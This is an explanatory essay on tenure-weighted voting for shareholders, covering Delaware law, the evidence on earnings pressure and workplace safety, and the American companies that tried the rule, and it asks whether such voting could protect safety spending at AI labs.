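# Tenure-weighted voting as a defence against short-termism in AI labs

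## What is tenure-weighted voting, and how does it shift power?

Tenure-weighted voting, or tenure voting, gives a company share extra votes once the same owner has held it for a waiting period, usually two to four years. The vote multiple is the number of votes a long-held share carries for each vote of a newly bought one. When the owner sells, the share returns to one vote and the waiting period restarts for the buyer. Lawyers also call this time-phased or time-weighted voting. French and Italian law both provide for it, and a dozen or so American companies have tried it.

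Supporters present the rule as a remedy for short-termism, which means giving up investments worth more than they cost in order to improve near-term results. Critics answer that it mainly lets founders, families and governments keep control of companies while owning less of them. The dispute matters for AI labs that have sold shares to the public or plan to. Safety investment includes the money, computing power and staff time a lab spends on making its AI systems less dangerous, and the releases it delays or cancels for that purpose. It requires sacrifices now, so a shareholder who plans to sell soon has little reason to want it. Whether different voting rules could protect it depends first on which decisions shareholders can influence by voting.

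### What shareholders vote on

Most large American public companies incorporate in Delaware, as *Will Tenure Voting Give Corporate Managers Lifetime Tenure?* (Edelman, Jiang and Thomas, 2018) notes. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, a board manages the company or oversees those who do, unless the company's charter (its founding document) provides otherwise. The board's role includes setting long-term plans and strategy, and hiring and firing executives, according to the State of Delaware's guide *The Delaware Way*. Courts will not second-guess such decisions, even unwise ones, if most of the directors had no conflict of interest and the board acted carefully and in good faith. At an AI lab, the board and the executives it appoints decide the research budget, how much computing power the safety team gets and when the next model is released, and shareholders have no binding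 vote on any of these decisions.

Shareholders elect the board. The Delaware Code's *§ 211. Meetings of stockholders* requires a yearly election of directors, and holders of a majority of the voting shares can usually remove a director between elections, with or without a reason. By default the candidates with the most votes win, so unopposed candidates win however few votes they get. Votes start to matter when a dissatisfied investor nominates its own candidates, which lawyers call a proxy contest. Even then, Delaware allows a company to slow the challenger down by dividing its board into three classes and electing one each year. The challenger then needs two annual elections to win a majority.

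Shareholders also vote on mergers and charter amendments, both of which need a majority of all outstanding voting shares under the Delaware Code. These votes let shareholders block a proposal. According to Open Casebook, a free legal textbook, only the board can propose a charter amendment, so shareholders who want to write a safety commitment into the charter cannot start the process themselves. *Defending Shareholder Democracy* (Rodrigues, 2026) calls this power to block a "veto vote" and gives Tesla's move from Delaware to Texas as an example.

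Other votes are only advisory. The board may award executives' pay even if shareholders vote against it, according to *Prepping for Proxy Season* by FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator. Proposals that shareholders write themselves do not bind the company either, though companies can feel pressure to heed them (Attanayake, 2026, *SEC Move Would Make it Harder for Shareholders to Push Companies*). Shareholders may find it harder to get these proposals onto the ballot, because on September 16, 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, proposed to scrap the federal rule on when companies must include them (*Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)*, 2026). In December, opponents were still lobbying Congress against the change, with talking points from McRitchie's *Lobby Day* (2026).

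So shareholders can influence safety spending by electing directors who will defend or cut it, and by accepting or refusing a buyer who would do either. Tenure-weighted voting changes how much weight each shareholder has in those decisions.

### One share, one vote and the alternatives

Delaware's default is one share, one vote, however long the owner has held the share. A company's charter can change this. The best-known alternative is dual-class shares, in which some shares permanently carry more votes than others. Founders usually keep the high-vote shares and sell the low-vote ones to the public. Becht (2024), in *Loyalty Voting Structures*, calculates that a founder whose shares carry ten votes each needs only 9.1% of the company's shares to hold half the votes. At twenty votes each, the founder needs only 4.8%.

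The wedge is the gap between a holder's share of the votes and their share of the company's value. It is about 41 percentage points for the founder with ten-vote shares. A large wedge worries investors because the person making decisions bears little of the loss from bad ones.

Tenure voting also produces a wedge, but with a single class of shares, and on paper any owner can earn the extra votes by waiting. Edelman and colleagues place it between the two other systems because managers must go on owning a substantial block to keep control, whereas a founder with dual-class shares can keep it with a negligible stake. People often call the shares "loyalty shares". Becht thinks the name is misleading because these are ordinary shares, and other schemes with the same name reward long holding financially, for example with warrants (rights to buy more shares at a fixed price).

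### How the votes add up

A holder's share of the votes is that holder's shares, with the long-held ones multiplied by the vote multiple, divided by all the company's shares weighted the same way. If *m* is the multiple, *a* and *b* are the holder's long-held and newer shares, and *A* and *B* are the company-wide totals of each, then:

vote share = (*m* × *a* + *b*) ÷ (*m* × *A* + *B*)

Suppose a company has 100 shares. Insiders (founders, managers, directors and controlling families) own 30 and long-term funds own 20, and both groups have held their shares for years. Recent buyers own the other 50. If each long-held share carries two votes, the insiders cast 60 of the 150 votes, the funds 40 and the recent buyers 50. The insiders' share of the vote therefore rises from 30% to 40%.

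| Vote multiple | Insiders (30% of shares) | Long-term funds (20%) | Recent buyers (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| 2 | 40% | 26.7% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 45% | 30% | 25% |
| 10 | 54.5% | 36.4% | 9.1% |

Insiders and long-term funds gain voting power in the same proportion, all of it from the recent buyers. So at this company, supporters are right that power moves to patient investors, and critics are right that the biggest of these are the insiders.

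The size of the multiple affects control more than the percentages suggest. At 2 or 3, no group has a majority and any two can outvote the third, so the insiders need the support of either the funds or the recent buyers to keep their board. At 5, the insiders hold exactly half the votes. At 10, they have a majority, and the funds can no longer defeat them even with every recent buyer's support, although the higher multiple has raised the funds' own share to more than a third.

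If every shareholder qualifies for the extra votes, the multiple cancels out of the formula and the insiders are back at 30% of the votes, as they are if no one qualifies. Tenure voting shifts power only when holding periods differ, so a holder's power depends on what other shareholders do. Insiders' voting power grows whenever another long-term holder sells, even if the insiders buy no more shares.

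It also depends on whose holding periods the company can see. American investors mostly hold shares in street name, so the register lists a bank or broker, not who owns the shares or since when. French companies count only the time a share has been registered in the owner's own name. If the long-term funds in the example never register, their 20 shares count once each, like a newcomer's. The insiders' share of the votes rises to 46.2% at a multiple of 2, 56.3% at 3 and 81.1% at 10. The funds have held their shares as long as the insiders, but their share of the votes falls from 20% under one share, one vote to 15.4%, 12.5% and 5.4%. Becht argues that tenure voting usually works this way in practice, because most institutional investors (the funds, insurers, banks and pension schemes that hold shares for others) find it impossible to register.

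### The forms it takes

In Europe, shareholders typically get two votes per share after holding their shares for two years. France made this the default for listed companies in 2014, according to *Visual Comparative Corporate Law* from ECGI, a European research institute on corporate governance; a company that wants one share, one vote has to opt out. Italy has allowed listed companies to adopt the same rule since 2014, as *Bolstering Family Control* (Bajo, Barbi and colleagues, 2020) describes. Companies can vary the terms. Becht gives two examples: the French drinks group Pernod Ricard, which sets the waiting period at ten years, and Campari, which moved its legal seat from Italy to the Netherlands and offers two votes per share after two years, five after five and ten after ten.

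American plans have been fewer and have given long-term holders more votes per share. *Tenure Voting and the U.S. Public Company* (Berger, Solomon and Benjamin, 2016) lists twelve companies that used tenure voting over three decades, most often granting ten votes per share after four years of ownership. All twelve presumed that shares held in street name (registered to a broker rather than the owner) were short-term unless the owner proved otherwise. At one of them, J.M. Smucker, the ten votes apply only to certain decisions.

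Plans also differ in how they start. Berger and colleagues call a plan "low-high" if every share begins with one vote and earns more if it is held long enough. In a "high-low" plan, existing holders get the high vote at once, and a share drops to one vote when it changes hands. The machine-tool maker Cincinnati Milacron, which the Geier family controlled, chose a high-low plan. Existing shareholders got ten votes per share immediately, while anyone who bought later had to wait 36 months. All twelve American companies used high-low plans.

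A high-low plan doesn't change the balance of voting power on its first day, because every shareholder qualifies for the higher voting rate. Power shifts as shareholders sell their shares. If the 50 shares not held by insiders or long-term funds change owners in the following months, the insiders' share of the votes rises from 30% to 54.5%. Under a low-high plan, the insiders would have to complete the waiting period first.

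High-low plans also reduce how much new shares dilute existing shareholders' voting power, which matters to any company that must keep raising money. If the same company sells 50 new shares to the public after adopting a ten-vote plan and before any old share has changed hands, the insiders will own 20% of the company but cast 300 of 1,050 votes, or 28.6%. Milacron's directors said one of their aims was to raise capital without weakening managers' ability to concentrate on long-term value.

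### Longer horizons or safer incumbents

The simplest of the three arguments that tenure voting lengthens horizons is that giving long-term shareholders more voting weight than recent buyers helps their preferred directors win board elections more often. This works only if holding shares for a long time indicates concern for the distant future. Berger and colleagues concede that it may not, and that long-term holders are not necessarily wiser about the company's long-term interests. An index fund, for instance, keeps a share for as long as the company stays in the index, whatever its managers think of the company's plans.

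Extra votes might also persuade investors to hold their shares for longer. Berger and colleagues imagine an owner who is offered another investment in exchange for a share. Suppose the share is worth $100 with a single vote and $102 with the prospect of more, and the other investment is worth $101. The owner would then keep the share only under tenure voting. The argument depends on investors valuing votes, and some evidently do, since Alphabet's non-voting shares traded below its one-vote shares at the time of the paper. But a fund with half a percent of a company will rarely decide an election, whether it has one vote per share or ten, and Berger and colleagues expect that in many situations the value of the votes will not outweigh other considerations.

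Tenure-weighted voting may also change how managers behave, even without an election. Executives have reason to watch this quarter's share price if a coalition of recent buyers can remove them. Dallas and Barry, in *Long-Term Shareholders and Time-Phased Voting*, suggest that reducing short-term shareholders' influence may encourage managers to act in the company's long-term interest. Berger and colleagues add that shareholders whose votes grow with time have more reason to study the company and supervise its board, and so may be more willing to back investments that pay off slowly.

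Critics use the same arithmetic to predict entrenchment, the protection of managers or controlling owners from removal whether or not they perform well. Insiders tend to hold their shares the longest, and they can easily register them because they do not plan to trade. Many European plans let the extra votes pass to heirs and relatives without starting a new holding period. Dallas and Barry acknowledge that the rule can let controlling shareholders keep control with a smaller stake, and call it a milder form of dual-class stock. Becht goes further and regards it as dual-class stock in disguise, harder to administer and less transparent to outsiders.

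Kupor (2019), in *Tenure Voting and Rethinking What's Fair in Corporate Governance*, replies that every investor can earn the extra votes and that managers who sell lose them. Kupor has an interest here, since his venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invested in the Long-Term Stock Exchange, whose listing rules allow tenure voting. His reply is sound for the rule as written, but weaker against Becht, who complains that the funds cannot in practice collect the votes they have waited for.

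Tenure voting can also lengthen a company's horizon by entrenching its controlling shareholders. Vos reports a near-consensus among participants at a 2018 roundtable in Brussels that tenure voting does not make institutional or small investors hold shares for longer, but can shield controlling shareholders from short-term market pressure. If they were right, a company with tenure voting follows the priorities of whoever controls it. At an AI lab, the extra votes would then protect the controlling shareholders equally well whether they chose to maintain safety spending or cut it.

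## Do impatient shareholders really make companies cut long-term spending?

If a company's share price already reflects the profits that today's research will bring in ten years, a shareholder who plans to sell next month wants that research as much as one who plans to stay. Impatience does damage only if investors misjudge long-term spending and managers respond by cutting it.

### Why managers might cut what pays late

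Outsiders can see how much a company spends on research but can't easily tell whether the research is any good, so they judge managers by this quarter's profit, which they can see. American accounting rules add to the temptation to cut research. As Terry (2023) explains in *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism*, a company must subtract research and development (R&D) from its profits as it spends the money, whereas it spreads the cost of equipment over several years. Cancelling $1 million of research raises this year's pre-tax profit by $1 million, while cancelling a $1 million machine that would have lasted ten years raises it by only about $100,000. At an AI lab, the salaries of safety researchers would mostly reduce profit at once, while the cost of the chips it buys would reduce it gradually.

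Stock analysts publish forecasts of companies' profits, and missing one can hurt both a company's share price and its managers. eBay's share price fell 22% after the company missed the forecast for the last quarter of 2004 by one cent, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017). Terry finds that top executives earn 3.6% more when their company just meets its forecast than when it just misses. They are also 2.8 percentage points less likely to leave in the following year (the average risk is 12.3%).

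Even investors who aren't naive can push managers to cut long-term spending. They know most companies can find an extra cent of earnings by trimming something, so they suspect that a company that misses its forecast had nothing left to trim. One finance chief compared a missed forecast to a cockroach, because anyone who sees one assumes there are hundreds behind the walls. A manager who refuses to trim therefore looks worse than the others, even if every investor would prefer that nobody trimmed. Berger and colleagues add that short-term investors have often sold their shares before any damage to the company's long-term prospects shows.

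### What finance chiefs admit

*The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) reports interviews with executives and a survey of 401 finance executives in late 2003. To reach a profit target, 80% of those surveyed would cut spending on areas such as R&D, advertising and maintenance, and 55% would delay a new project even if that sacrificed a little value. Only 8% would change their accounting assumptions. One executive pointed out that an auditor can challenge an accounting choice but not an ordinary business decision.

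The survey also asked executives to imagine a company that pays 12% a year for its capital and finds a project that would return 16% at no extra risk, so the project is worth doing. It would reduce this quarter's earnings by ten cents per share. When the company could take the project and still meet the analysts' forecast exactly, executives put the chance of going ahead at 80% on average. When taking it meant missing the forecast by ten cents, the average fell to 59%, and the proportion who were certain to go ahead fell from 45% to 18%. The average fell further, to 52%, when the company was already fifty cents short of the forecast. That would be odd if managers cared only about meeting the forecast, so they seem to dislike any drop in reported earnings.

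At technology companies, 90% of executives said they would reduce discretionary spending, compared with 79% elsewhere, and 72% would delay a project, compared with 53%. The answers were about the same whether insiders owned a lot of the company or a little. That is a problem for tenure voting, which often strengthens insiders in the hope that they will resist such cuts. Executives at private companies were no more restrained. There, 86% would cut, compared with 80% at public companies, though only 46 private companies answered and the gap may be chance. Some of the pressure to hit targets evidently comes from outside the stock market.

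Graham and colleagues warn that surveys measure beliefs, which may not match actions, and that executives may repeat what they learned in business school. Only about one in ten of the executives approached replied, and the sacrifices they admitted to were mostly small or moderate. Still, people rarely exaggerate how willing they are to waste their employer's money. Graham and colleagues also cite research on company accounts, including a 1998 paper by Brian Bushee, as evidence that companies do sell assets or cut R&D to reach their targets.

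### Research budgets near the forecast

Terry looked for cuts to long-term spending in the accounts of about 1,500 American public companies between 1990 and 2018. In the data from 2003 onwards, about 1.8 companies landed just above the forecast for every one just below it. If only luck separated the two groups, they would be about the same size.

R&D grew 4.4 percentage points less at companies that just met the forecast than at those that just missed it. Sales and administrative spending, which also reduces profit immediately, grew 3.5 points less. Investment in buildings and equipment showed no clear difference, as one would expect if managers chose cuts for their effect on this year's profit. Growth in patents over the next four years was 23% lower, so the companies had probably done less research rather than just relabelled it. Companies that cut research are more likely to end up just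 meeting the forecast, and Terry uses the comparison to detect them, not to measure the effect of meeting a forecast.

If these cuts hurt companies, it's strange that boards put up with the pressure behind them. Terry's explanation is that managers, left alone, would spend too much on research because it brings them prestige and a larger organisation to run. Owners want research to continue until the last dollar brings in one dollar of future profit, valued in today's money. Suppose managers also get a personal benefit worth *b* from each dollar of research, and each dollar raises their expected penalty for missing the forecast by *p*. They will stop at the point where:

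return on the last dollar = 1 − *b* + *p*

With no penalty, managers keep spending on research until the last dollar returns less than it cost. If the board sets *p* equal to *b*, the company does the amount of research that maximises its value.

Terry then fits a more realistic version to company data. In this version, short-term pressure raises the average company's value by about 1%, but slows economic growth by 0.05 percentage points a year and leaves society worse off by the equivalent of about 1% of its consumption. Society loses because much of the benefit of research goes to other companies and to customers, and the company that pays for the research ignores those gains.

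The result depends on managers wanting too much research. If they don't, the pressure reduces value for shareholders too. But if Terry is right, giving long-term shareholders more votes would not remove the pressure, because the pressure also makes their shares more valuable. The loss to society would remain, and AI safety may have the same problem, since much of its benefit goes to people who own no shares in the lab.

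### The case that markets are patient enough

Some scholars doubt that impatient shareholders are much of a problem. Dent (2010), in *The Essential Unity of Shareholders and the Myth of Investor Short-Termism*, argues that nearly all shareholders want the highest possible share value, and that executives promoted the idea of the impatient investor to protect their own power. On this view, tenure voting would protect the executives who cause the trouble. Mark Roe, a law professor whom Berger and colleagues quote, wrote in 2013 that the short-termism of financial markets was "widely believed but not proven", and that much of the evidence pointed the other way.

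Economy-wide figures seem to count against the view that impatient shareholders make companies cut long-term spending. *Are US Firms and Markets Becoming more short term oriented* cites the economist Steven Kaplan's point that share prices were at historic highs relative to earnings, which suggests that investors were paying for growth far in the future. Corporate R&D spending was also at a record high, and investors kept buying Amazon's shares through years of losses.

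This is good evidence that stock market investors will finance distant profits they believe in, but weaker evidence against the trimming that Terry measures. Total R&D can set a record every year even while companies close to their forecasts trim their budgets, and a loss of 0.05 points of growth would be too small to notice in a national chart. Amazon's investors could also see sales rising, while a company that spends money to prevent accidents has no comparable number to show its investors.

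### Injuries at companies that just meet forecasts

Companies don't report workplace safety spending separately from general expenses, and its benefit is the accidents it prevents. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, examined whether more workers get hurt when a company is close to missing its profit forecast.

UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings* describes a study of injury records that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace-safety regulator, collected from individual factories, warehouses and other sites between 2002 and 2011. The researchers linked more than 35,000 yearly site records to 868 parent companies, leaving out regulated and financial firms. They then compared companies that had met their earnings forecast, or beaten it by no more than two cents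 per share, with companies that had missed it or beaten it comfortably.

The median injury rate was 4.24 per 100 employees at companies that met or narrowly beat analysts' earnings forecasts, compared with 3.69 at other companies. After controlling for other differences between sites and companies, Caskey and Ozel found a gap of 5% to 15%, depending on the method, which they summarise as roughly 12%.

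The pattern is hard to explain without the forecast. Caskey and Ozel found the highest injury rates between the companies that beat their forecasts easily and those that missed by a lot, where a little extra effort could decide whether a company reached its target. If busy factories alone explained this, companies that beat their forecasts easily should have had as many injuries, and if financial trouble alone did, the worst rates should have been at companies that missed by a lot. Some companies that narrowly missed had presumably pushed their workers harder too, so the comparison would understate the effect. It is still a correlation, since companies were not assigned to their forecasts at random.

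Caskey and Ozel found signs of two causes of the injuries. Companies that just met forecasts produced more per employee, and at those companies a 10% rise in output per employee was associated with about 1% more injuries, relative to the others. Injuries also rose where discretionary spending per employee fell unusually far. This link is less direct, because the accounts don't show how much of the shortfall would have gone on safety.

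The effect was weaker where companies faced more pressure to prevent injuries. Among companies that just met their forecasts, injury rates were about 6.4% lower where unions were stronger and 4.8% lower in states where workers' compensation insurance cost more, according to figures quoted in The Pump Handle, a public-health blog. Companies with a lot of government business, which could lose contracts over a bad safety record, also had fewer injuries.

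Caskey and Ozel think managers and workers mostly overlook safety when a target is close, because the costs of an injury are delayed and indirect. A forthcoming paper by Carnahan, Rabier and McVay, described in the Foster School of Business article *When Companies Scramble to Meet Earnings Targets, Who Pays the Price?*, supports a harsher reading. They compared worksites within the same company and found that, in years of earnings pressure, safety and pay violations rose at sites with a larger share of non-white frontline workers. Where that share was 60%, the chance of a detected violation was 54% above the baseline. McVay says companies often leave a problem alone because paying the fine is cheaper than fixing it.

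Tenure voting could help only if the first account is right. A patient shareholder has reason to stop managers from overlooking a cost the company will bear later, but no financial reason to stop them from breaking a rule when the fine is smaller than the saving. Earlier research by Cohn and Wardlaw gives the first account some support for ordinary injuries, since it found that a company's value tends to fall when its injury rate rises.

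### Does it matter who owns the shares?

Caskey and Ozel measured pressure from forecasts. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, come closer to testing the effect of impatient shareholders by following companies that left the stock market. After private-equity firms bought 244 listed companies between 1997 and 2007, annual injuries per employee fell by 11% to 15% relative to similar workplaces. The improvement appeared in the second year and lasted at least until the fourth. It was larger at companies where fast-trading institutional investors had held a lot of the shares, as one would expect if those investors had made the companies less safe.

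Cohn and colleagues call that interpretation speculative. Another reason for caution is that private-equity firms usually buy companies to resell them, so the new owners were not especially patient. They did watch more closely, though, and executives described collecting more information throughout the company after a buyout, sometimes including safety records. The companies whose injury rates fell furthest were also more likely to return to the stock market later, which is usually the most profitable way for the owner to sell. An owner who can see the safety record and expects the next buyer to look at it may protect workers without planning to keep the company.

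Gilje and Wittry (2021), in *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, made a similar comparison in the opposite direction, tracking 4,257 American coal mines, some of which passed from private owners to listed companies. After such a change, violations that inspectors judged unlikely to cause an accident rose by nearly 57%, and deaths rose about fourfold relative to the average for all the mines. Coal output per hour of work rose by 13.2%. Violations most likely to cause an accident did not increase, so managers were taking risks that would usually not lead to one.

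The decline in safety at mines bought by listed companies came entirely from years when coal prices were falling. Gilje and Wittry suggest that a private mine's owner can tell when coal prices are to blame for poor results, but scattered shareholders can't tell bad luck from bad management, so managers of listed companies try to look competent by pushing harder for results. They found no trends at the mines before the purchases, but listed companies chose which mines to buy, which could still bias the comparison. In a 2022 version, they still report that safety deteriorates but drop the word "dramatically". They also cite earlier research on a law that made shareholders better informed without making them more patient. It required mine owners to publish safety records in their financial reports, and the mines became safer and less productive.

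Market attention can also protect workers. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports that companies followed by more analysts have lower injury rates, and that their managers discuss safety more often in calls with investors. The difference in injury rates is larger where unions and internal oversight are weak. This is compatible with Caskey and Ozel's result if analysts' questions improve safety all year but their forecasts harm it when a company is about to miss one. A stable controlling owner doesn't always prevent harm from earnings pressure either. UCLA Anderson Review mentions a 2021 paper in which Chinese state-owned companies emitted more toxic gas when under pressure to deliver earnings.

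The chemicals company DuPont is the clearest example of shareholders themselves applying the pressure. Michaels (2025), who ran OSHA from 2009 to early 2017, recalls DuPont cutting costs and letting its safety programme deteriorate while activist shareholders pressed for higher profits. That is one regulator's judgement. Berger and colleagues recount that the activist fund Trian lost a proxy contest at DuPont in the spring of 2015. By the end of the year, the chief executive had decided to step down and the company had adopted policies that Trian's founder favoured, including larger share buybacks. Extra votes for long-term holders would not have changed the result of the contest, because they would have favoured the board, which won without them.

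### From factories and mines to AI labs

Safety spending at an AI lab has the same features that seem to make workplace safety vulnerable. Outsiders struggle to judge its quality, success means nothing happens, and cutting it can improve the next set of results. A lab can also speed up production by shortening the tests before a release. The coal mines are the closest match for the most serious dangers. A catastrophic AI accident is unlikely in any one quarter, so managers who weaken the protection against it will usually see the gain but not the harm.

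A 12% higher injury rate in factories can't be converted into a percentage of an AI lab's safety budget or a number of weeks of testing. A lab also may not have a profit forecast to meet. If investors expect losses for now, they may judge it on revenue, users or how its latest model compares with a rival's. A delayed release could hurt all of those more than a few cents of safety spending would hurt a manufacturer's earnings. Researchers can't repeat Caskey and Ozel's test on AI labs, because there are only a few labs and they don't have a decade of comparable accident records.

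The largest difference between factories and AI labs may be how much of the harm the company pays for. When workers are injured, an employer can face higher insurance premiums, lose a government contract and find it harder to recruit, and Caskey and Ozel found less damage where those costs were higher. Much of the harm from an unsafe AI system could fall on people who are neither employees nor customers of the lab. Unless courts, regulators or customers make the lab pay for that harm, pressure to cut safety could be stronger than in a factory, and a shareholder who intended to stay for twenty years would have less financial reason to resist it.

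## What happened at American companies that tried it?

Most of the twelve American companies that tried tenure voting gave short-termism as one of their reasons, but in the mid-1980s a more pressing reason was to prevent hostile takeovers, in which buyers purchased shares directly from shareholders against the board's wishes. *Dual-Class Share Structure* (Xu, 2020) explains that tenure voting raised the number of shares such a buyer needed. If every existing share carries ten votes and every newly bought share carries one, the buyer must acquire 91 of every 100 shares to outvote the remaining holders, or wait years for the extra votes.

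*Will Tenure Voting Give Corporate Managers Lifetime Tenure?* summarises what Dallas and Barry found in the companies' tenure-voting plans. Half of the companies let the board issue shares that carried the full number of votes immediately, and often conceded in their filings that this was a takeover defence. A third required large investors to notify the company when they reached 5% of the shares, and restarted the waiting period for any who didn't.

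### Two court cases

Richardson-Vicks was the first company to defend such a plan in court, and it lost. When Unilever tried to buy the company in 1985, the board responded by giving shareholders one new preferred share for every five ordinary shares they owned. Each preferred share carried 25 votes, but if it was sold, it carried only five until the buyer had held it for 36 months. A shareholder with five ordinary shares and one preferred share therefore had 30 votes, while someone who bought those six shares had ten at first.

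A federal court in New York blocked the plan in *Unilever v. Richardson-Vicks*. The company's charter let the board issue new kinds of stock, but the court held that this stock was in effect two classes, because recently sold shares had fewer votes than the rest. It also held that taking votes away when shares were sold restricted shareholders' freedom to sell, and that Delaware law required the consent of the shareholders affected, which the board had not sought.

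Milacron's board did get shareholder approval before adopting the ten-vote plan described earlier. One shareholder sued anyway, and in *Williams v. Geier* (1996) the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the plan. A lower court had treated it as a takeover defence and examined whether it was a reasonable response to a threat. The Supreme Court decided that, because shareholders had approved the plan, judges should instead defer to the board as they would on an ordinary business decision. It also saw no evidence that the plan's main purpose was to take votes away from anyone.

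The shareholder vote was a weak safeguard. Berger and colleagues note that insiders held more than half of the votes, which made approval virtually certain, and that fewer than half of the outside shareholders supported the plan. The judges accepted that the plan would strengthen the insiders' control in practice, but stressed that it offered every shareholder the same terms. Some Delaware lawyers and judges have questioned whether the decision would survive another challenge, but it remains the main authority for the view that tenure voting is legal in Delaware.

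### Why listed companies can't adopt it now

By the time Milacron won, the stock exchanges had stopped allowing companies to adopt tenure voting the way it had. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) had long required one share, one vote, but its rival Nasdaq had no such rule, and companies that feared takeovers were asking for more freedom. In 1984 the NYSE suspended its policy. Ten of the twelve companies adopted tenure voting between June 1984 and June 1987.

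The following year, the SEC adopted Rule 19c-4, which barred exchanges from listing companies that cut existing shareholders' voting rights in this way. According to Xu, the SEC mainly doubted that shareholders' consent meant much, because small shareholders had little reason to study a proposal before approving it and managers could pressure large ones. In 1990 a federal appeals court struck the rule down because Congress had not given the SEC power over how companies distribute votes.

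The SEC then pressed the exchanges to adopt a similar policy themselves, and approved the result in 1994. The policy bars listed companies from "disparately" reducing or restricting the votes of existing shareholders, and lists "time-phased voting plans" as its first example. A company can still adopt tenure voting before it goes public. Roper Industries and Shaw Group had done so in 1992 and 1993, between the court's decision and the new policy.

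An AI lab that has not yet listed could therefore write tenure voting into its charter, but one already listed on the NYSE or Nasdaq probably could not. According to Dallas and Barry, the companies that adopted the rule when they went public gave the extra votes immediately to existing shares, but not to the new shares they sold to the public.

Suppose founders own 20 shares in a company and venture capital funds own 60, and the company sells 20 new shares to the public. If the old shares carry ten votes each and the new shares carry one, the public owns 20% of the company but casts 2.4% of the votes, and the founders cast 24.4%. Venture capital funds usually sell after a company lists, and their shares lose the extra votes when they do. Once the funds have sold everything, the founders cast 71.4% of the votes without buying any more shares, and they keep that majority at least until the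 new owners complete the waiting period.

### The case for letting companies try again

Berger and colleagues argue that the exchanges' policy does not forbid tenure voting at companies that are already listed. They say the policy bans only "disparate" reductions in voting rights, and that tenure voting treats all shareholders alike because nobody loses a vote when the plan starts and anyone can earn more by waiting. This reading is hard to reconcile with the policy's explicit mention of time-phased plans.

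They have a better argument about why the exchanges put those plans on the list. Every American plan that existed in 1994 treated shares held through a broker, or in "street name", as short-term. When a plan began, investors with such shares kept one vote per share while registered holders went to four, five or ten. This disparately reduced the first group's voting power, which a plan that could track every owner would not do. The exchanges have also promised to apply the policy flexibly and to consider a company's business reasons. But as of 2018, Edelman, Jiang and Thomas knew of no listed company that had tested this reading.

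Berger and colleagues recommend giving long-held shares three votes each after three years, or up to five after five years, instead of the usual ten. They would also limit the percentage of votes any one shareholder can cast. In the example above, three votes per long-held share would leave the founders with 42.9% of the votes after the venture capital funds sold, so the founders would need some outside support to win an election.

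The paper's evidence that the market has become impatient is weaker. Berger and colleagues report that the average holding period for an American share was about seventeen weeks, compared with three to five years between 1960 and 1980. Edelman and colleagues also find that trading has sped up greatly, but they trace the increase to a small set of investors, such as high-frequency traders, who repeatedly buy and sell the same shares. Most large institutions don't trade this way. The median institution replaced about 38% of its portfolio a year between 1990 and 2015, and large shareholders had been trading less since the financial crisis. A company can have a very short average holding period even though the same funds own most of it year after year.

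This partly supports the case for tenure voting, since there are more patient investors than the seventeen-week figure suggests. They would get the extra votes only if the company could identify them.

### Who counts as a long-term holder

American investors once owned paper certificates, and clerks at brokerage firms processed each sale by hand. Around 1970 the clerks fell so far behind that more than a hundred firms went bankrupt or had to sell to stronger competitors. The industry responded by keeping the certificates in one place and under one name. A partnership called Cede & Co. now holds substantially all American shares on behalf of a central depository, and brokers and banks keep their own records of which customers own which shares.

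Before a shareholder meeting, a company asks the depository which banks and brokers hold its shares, then reaches investors through them. Edelman and colleagues describe this process as prone to error even when the company only wants to know who owns its shares on a particular day. Tenure voting also requires it to know how long each investor has owned them, and the twelve companies left street-name investors to prove that themselves.

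The insurer Aflac still gives each share ten votes once its owner has held it for 48 months. Aflac's report on the votes at its May 2026 annual meeting, published by Boardroom Alpha, separates long-held shares registered directly in their owners' names from those whose owners claimed the extra votes through a broker. The percentages below are calculated from the report's figures.

| Aflac shares, May 2026 | Number | Share of company | Share of votes |
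|---|---|---|---|
| Registered directly, ten votes each | 85.5 million | 16.6% | 57.2% |
| Street name, ten votes claimed | 23.4 million | 4.5% | 15.6% |
| All others, one vote each | 406.3 million | 78.9% | 27.2% |

Owners of about a fifth of Aflac hold nearly three-quarters of the votes. Some of the remaining shares must belong to people who bought recently, and the report does not separate them from long-term holders who never claimed extra votes. But 4.5% looks low for the proportion of shares whose owners claimed through a broker. Edelman and colleagues estimate that in 2015 institutions with an expected holding period of at least three years owned 50% to 60% of the average listed company. Their estimate falls below 20% if they classify investors by type, counting pension funds as patient and mutual funds as less so. Even the lower estimate is several times 4.5%, though a generally patient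 fund may have bought Aflac only recently.

Outsiders can also qualify for the extra votes at Aflac. A trust that holds shares for Japan Post Holdings, a Japanese company, has owned them long enough to do so, according to an Aflac filing carried by InsuranceNewsNet. On the 2026 totals, a tenth of Aflac's shares at ten votes each would carry about 34% of the votes. The trust has agreed to limit its holding to 10% of the shares or the number that carries 22.5% of the votes, whichever is greater. The rule can therefore give a long-term outside investor enough power that a company wants to limit it. However, a single large investor can handle the paperwork far more easily than a fund with thousands of small holdings.

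Supporters hoped technology would solve the problem. In December 2016 the retailer Overstock became the first public company to offer digital shares, which buyers could own in their own names. Since 2017 Delaware has let companies keep their share registers on a blockchain, a shared digital record of transactions. Such a register could count each owner's holding period automatically. Experts warned at the time that the change could take years, and in 2026 Aflac was still sorting its shares by categories inherited from the paper era.

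### What changed at the twelve companies

Dallas and Barry studied the twelve companies to find out whether tenure voting had changed who owned and controlled them. The companies worked in industries from insurance to agriculture but were otherwise rather alike. Families controlled ten of them, all had been in business for more than twenty years before they adopted the rule, most were based in the south-eastern United States, and nine had links to one another through their directors. They may have copied the idea from each other, as Milacron did when it based its plan on J.M. Smucker's. A sample of a dozen similar companies can't show how tenure voting would work at a young technology company, and it makes the rule's effects hard to separate from everything else that was happening to old family businesses.

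Tenure voting did not lead investors to hold their shares for longer. The proportion of long-term shares fell after companies adopted it. Some decline was inevitable, because high-low plans start with every existing share classed as long-term. But the proportion kept falling after the early years, which Edelman and colleagues attribute to insiders selling while other shareholders took little interest in the extra votes. Dallas and Barry suggest that investors may not have known about a rule that so few companies used.

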